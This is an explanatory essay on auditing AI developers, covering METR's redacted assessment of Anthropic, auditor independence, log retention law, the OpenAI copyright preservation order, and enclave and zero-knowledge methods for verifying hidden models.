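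Part of this disagreement is about the criterion. If the threshold requires an observed speed-up of 2, an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 doesn't establish whether it has been met. If a reasonable *expectation* of 2 is enough, the case that it has been met is much stronger. It is also unclear how much of the speed-up must come from AI. If AI supplied 80 per cent of a doubling, it would have produced a speed-up of about 1.8 alone, so a strict reader could say that AI had not yet produced a doubling. Cotra reports that Anthropic, in a securities filing in the same week as METR's assessment, said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

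### What the redactions kept from readers

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

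METR used that right to publish a table of what it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the table lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing bottleneck details are a serious loss because readers can't examine the analysis behind what may be the assessment's most important finding, that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer could have reached a different number from the same material.

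Anthropic also withdrew a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. This limit differs from redaction because the auditor still knows the answer after a redaction.

Redactions removed much less from other METR reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole misalignment review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Redactions were heavy when the evidence was about how to build better models faster, which competitors would like to know. The stated reason is therefore believable,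 though a company that wanted to hide something would give the same one.

Readers' inability to see the evidence is not enough reason to dismiss the assessment. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, and investors still rely on their opinions. But the PCAOB can inspect an audit firm's working papers and penalise bad work, and no comparable body inspects METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR assessment. Either approach would let someone else check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

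### How much assurance did this provide?

The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues give a rough way to place these reviews.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about one system | Best current practice; proposed starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
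| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's query-based test of Mythos 5 fits level 1. I would put the autumn assessment somewhere between levels 1 and 2. It included interviews, internal data and a question about the company as a whole, which all fit level 2. But it addressed only one kind of risk, and the company removed a check that would have widened its scope.

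It was certainly not level 4. In 2025, after an earlier review of Anthropic, METR had accepted that its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so. But a company could perhaps withhold a set of test scores, and a small team working largely from data the company supplies might not notice.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it expires. This matters for METR's agreement that risk was low, which applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By the time METR published its review in November, Anthropic had newer models.

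### Paid in money or in access

METR takes no payment from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. But it uses large amounts of free model access from AI companies, including for work unrelated to auditing them.

This removes the most familiar conflict of interest, but others remain. METR needs the company's permission to do its next review, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. People also move between auditors and AI companies. One member of the assessment team discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require cooling-off periods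 for people who move in either direction.

Auditors who work closely with a company may also become reluctant to criticise it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

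Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. It is difficult to give auditors this access and also keep them independent, as he wants. Auditors could perhaps interview staff without working alongside them, or rotate before they become friends with staff, though each new auditor would then have to learn about the company from scratch.

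Donations are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every AI company, so the companies will probably have to fund many of them. Companies have long paid for their own financial audits, and that history gives some support to both critics and defenders of the arrangement. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron while approving its accounts. Companies still pay their auditors, but after Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring them.

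Financial audits have a decent but not excellent record. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for some part of the opinion in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and about 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. These figures exist only because an outside body checks the auditors, and there are no such figures for AI audits.

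The best evidence I know of on how auditors' pay affects their reports comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system on a random half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people remeasure some of the emissions. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants cut their pollution.

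The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to remeasure than a company's safety practices. Still, the experiment suggests that audits can improve a great deal if the company no longer picks its auditor and someone rechecks the work. An AI company could also pay into such a fund.

The Digital Services Act partly protects auditors' independence. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor may not have sold it related services in the previous twelve months or sell it any in the following twelve, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and must stop after ten consecutive years. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't pick the most lenient auditor. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors.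 Without one, I doubt that a rule about who pays would achieve much.

### Too few people who can do it

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or a little over half a year of work for one person. That is not much for a question that a company's safety policy depended on, but more money alone would not have added many people qualified to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because an auditor who has never trained a large model will not know which answers about training to doubt.

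The shortage is different in Europe. Accountancy firms have thousands of people who know how to draw a sample, trace a record and decline to give an opinion, but few who could judge whether a platform's recommendation algorithm reduces a risk. METR has nearly the opposite strengths. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors, and consortia and subcontracting for cases where no single organisation has all the expertise. A joint team would not be cheap, but its accountants could ask why the compute check disappeared and its researchers could question the benchmarks.

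## Can compliance be checked without disclosing the records?

Anthropic kept much of METR's best evidence out of the published assessment because competitors might have used it. Ordinary audits involve the same conflict between disclosure and confidentiality on a smaller scale. An auditor would like the hiring tool's log to contain every CV, every score and the recruiter's reason for every rejection. But those entries are applicants' personal data, and a competitor with enough of them could work out how the tool weighs a degree against experience. Security logs are sensitive too, since an attacker could learn from a record of attacks on a chatbot which ones worked.

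### Keep less, or keep more?

Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit logging. Under data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act, by contrast, requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

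The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a duty under EU law, so it doesn't flatly contradict the AI Act. But Article 12 of the AI Act lists no fields for most systems, so an employer can't cite it as a reason to log everything. The employer could easily justify logging the application number, score, software version, time and reviewer. Copying the full CV into every entry is much harder to justify, because the application number already identifies the file. The employer needs another reason to keep entries longer than the AI Act requires, such as that a rejected applicant can still sue. Bias tests are awkward because the auditor needs applicants' sex and ethnicity, which the tool doesn't otherwise need to hold.

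### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and much of the evidence is in users' conversations. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025).

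According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who built products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad, forced the company to break its promises to users, and rested on speculation about what the chats might contain. Law360 (2025) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June.

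Both sides later agreed that OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs would end on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The exception probably reflects data-protection law there, since an American court order does not count as a legal duty under the GDPR. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

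OpenAI could preserve the logs without disclosing them. It stored them separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team. Users still lost control over chats they had deleted, and the order came too late to recover anything OpenAI had erased before May.

The publishers got access to conversations through a separate sample. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He accepted that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that when one party controls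 the search tool, as OpenAI proposed, the other can argue that it cannot check whether the results are complete.

OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, made with an AI tool. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the publishers quote Judge Wang calling the data "unusable" at a hearing (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week after that hearing. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the court that it had no efficient way to search its logs. OpenAI rejects the allegations, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. In March 2026, Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

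The publishers needed so many conversations partly because they wanted to explore them. An auditor with a narrower question can sometimes get a reliable answer without seeing the records.

### Redacted logs with signed references

The simplest method is to give the auditor a redacted entry and a hash of the full one. Ojewale and colleagues design a shared log of hashes and redacted summaries that point to a more detailed internal log with stricter access. Between companies, signed references to log entries serve the same purpose.

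For application 4471, the employer could show the auditor the software version and the time of the review while hiding the name and score. If a court later orders the employer to produce the full entry, the auditor can check whether it matches the hash.

A plain hash can reveal a hidden field. The score is a whole number from 0 to 100, so anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the employer should add a long random number to each field before hashing it, and disclose that number only when disclosing the field. Hashing each field separately also lets the employer disclose the review time without the applicant's name.

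With an outside checkpoint, this method proves that nobody has changed the hidden entry since the employer committed to it. The auditor must still trust that the entry was true and that the employer did not redact the fields that mattered. The method requires negligible computation, but the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues does not address confidentiality, so a company would have to add its own encryption and access controls.

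### Testing a hidden model on secure hardware

Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed-off environment with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer.

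1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs an attestation that the key belongs to an enclave running that software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then upload the model and the test in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
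5. The chip signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes this record in a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on CPUs.

| | Enclave | Same processors, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
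| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer GPUs with built-in secure modes could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built that version.

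Accuracy was lower without the GPU partly because the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but this does not show that the two would get the same score, so a regulator who needs the original model's score should ask for the original to be tested.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, here Amazon, which also runs the cloud. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would let each reader choose which signature to trust, but it would make a leak more likely, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the model or the questions.

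### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. To use it here, a developer first publishes a commitment C, a short value that fixes the model's parameters W without revealing them. For a given input x and output y, it then proves this statement:

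There is a W, known to the developer, such that C is a commitment to W and f_W(x) = y.

Here f_W is the function the model computes with parameters W. For a test with questions x₁ to xₙ and agreed answers a₁ to aₙ, the developer can prove that f_W(xᵢ) = aᵢ for at least k of the questions.

With a cryptographic proof, the regulator has to trust the cryptography and the software that translates the model into equations, but not a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a provider could secretly serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. A proof would expose the swap only if the statement being proved specified the committed model as well as the input and the calculation.

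The proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. At that rate, a developer would need about four and a half days to produce proofs for the model's answers to 1,000 questions, and a regulator could check them all in about 40 minutes.

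That paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. The proof contains the actual parameters and intermediate values along a path through the network, so it reveals a small part of the model and in effect spot-checks the calculation. A regulator might well accept this for a routine check, but a developer with valuable parameters might not.

*NanoZK* (2026) makes the proofs smaller. The proof for each part of a layer stays under 4 kilobytes however wide the layer is, so its size doesn't reveal the model's dimensions. Proofs from an older tool grew to more than 14 megabytes before the tool ran out of memory. However, the paper reports measurements for whole layers only up to a width of 128, far narrower than the layers in commercial language models.

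### Which data trained the model?

An auditor may also want to know whether the vendor trained its tool on the test applications, or on CVs it had no right to use. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of this in a model's behaviour. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether someone trained a model on images from a particular image generator. In one experiment with Stable Diffusion, the test identified all 64 models trained on the generator's images and wrongly flagged four others, for an accuracy of 98.8 per cent.

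*Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that statistical tests can usually establish only that a model did use certain data. An auditor who worries about leakage needs evidence that the vendor did *not* use the test applications. That requires a complete training record, because a single unrecorded step could have included them. *Training Witnesses* proposes a method meant to establish both use and non-use with formal guarantees, partly by taking quick fingerprints of the model's state at each step. It builds on a slow method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, which saves checkpoints during training as evidence.

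Zero-knowledge proofs can cover training too. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the dataset and the model, and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the share of CVs that came from women. Another system, Confidential-PROFITT, lets a developer prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. This might suit a simple hiring tool, but training a language model takes far longer, involves random choices, and proceeds in steps that each depend on the previous one.

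*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that proving training on 512 tokens takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, though some of these figures are interpolated from smaller measurements. At that rate, one GPU would need about 8,000 years to prove that the larger model was trained on a trillion tokens. In practice, an auditor would have to choose a small random sample of the training for the developer to prove.

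Even a complete proof would only link the model to a dataset with a particular hash. The proof would still be valid if the vendor labeled a collection of CVs "used with consent" when the applicants had never agreed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research that found missing or unclear licensing information across widely used datasets.

### A score of 91 per cent

Suppose a regulator wants to check that the hiring tool passes at least nine in ten applicants whom recruiters would shortlist, but the vendor won't show anyone its model. The regulator and vendor agree to test the model in an enclave on 1,000 past applicants whom recruiters shortlisted. The vendor publishes the model's fingerprint, a hash that begins 7c1e, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.

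The enclave reports that the tool passed 910 of the 1,000. The regulator checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes of the enclave's software, the test code and the applications with the agreed ones. If everything matches and the chip is sound, the regulator knows that the model with fingerprint 7c1e scored 91 per cent on that test. The regulator can establish this without seeing the model's parameters or showing the vendor the applications.

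If each application took 1,000 tokens, the test would cost about $58 at the prototype's prices and run for about six days. On a secure GPU with the hoped-for fivefold overhead, it would take about seven hours.

A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same score without relying on the chip, but the vendor would have to see the applications to run the model on them. The vendor should therefore commit to the model before seeing the applications, and the auditor would need new ones for the next version. With either method, the vendor could submit 40 versions and publicise only the best. The regulator should ask for a count of all the runs, which is easy to keep if nobody can start one without the auditor.

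The regulator still doesn't know three things:

- **Whether the test was suitable.** The recruiters who shortlisted these applicants may have favoured a few universities. The enclave would sign the score just the same.
- **Whether the score transfers.** Next year's applicants may be different, and so may applicants for other jobs. Even for applicants like these, the margin of error runs from about 89 to 93 per cent.
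- **Whether employers use this model.** The vendor could test 7c1e and sell something else.

Schnabl and colleagues have a partial solution to the last of these. In their design, a second enclave handles everyday use. It loads a model only if its hash matches the audited one, and it signs every answer. The employer would then get evidence that each score came from 7c1e. But the enclave would add overhead to every score, and someone could still score applicants with another tool outside it. The proof also wouldn't cover the cut-off or the recruiters' reviews unless somebody added them to the audited software.

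### Sending an inspector instead

The alternative is to let an inspector read everything under a duty of confidentiality and report only a conclusion. An inspector can judge whether the test was suitable, follow up on anything unexpected and ask a recruiter what "reviewed" means in practice. However, everyone else has to trust the inspector's honesty and skill, and the company risks having its secrets leaked.

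In the copyright case, OpenAI similarly proposed in September 2024 to let the publishers' lawyers and experts search its training data on laptops it provided, in a single room in San Francisco. The court ordered this arrangement, which OpenAI called a "sandbox". The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* replies that the publishers had requested the change that caused the problem, that no actual data was lost and that they only had to rerun their searches. The inspectors were OpenAI's opponents in court, so the two sides had more reason to distrust each other than a regulator and a vendor usually would. Still, inspectors are better off if they control the machine, or at least keep their own copy of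 the results.

For the hiring tool, a regulator could reasonably use both methods. The enclave would establish the score, so nobody would have to trust the inspector's account of it. The inspector would examine the test data, compare the fingerprint on the live server with 7c1e and talk to recruiters. A visit would probably cost far more than the $58 test, but it could reveal that the recruiters have been approving rejections from a spreadsheet since February, which the enclave test could not.
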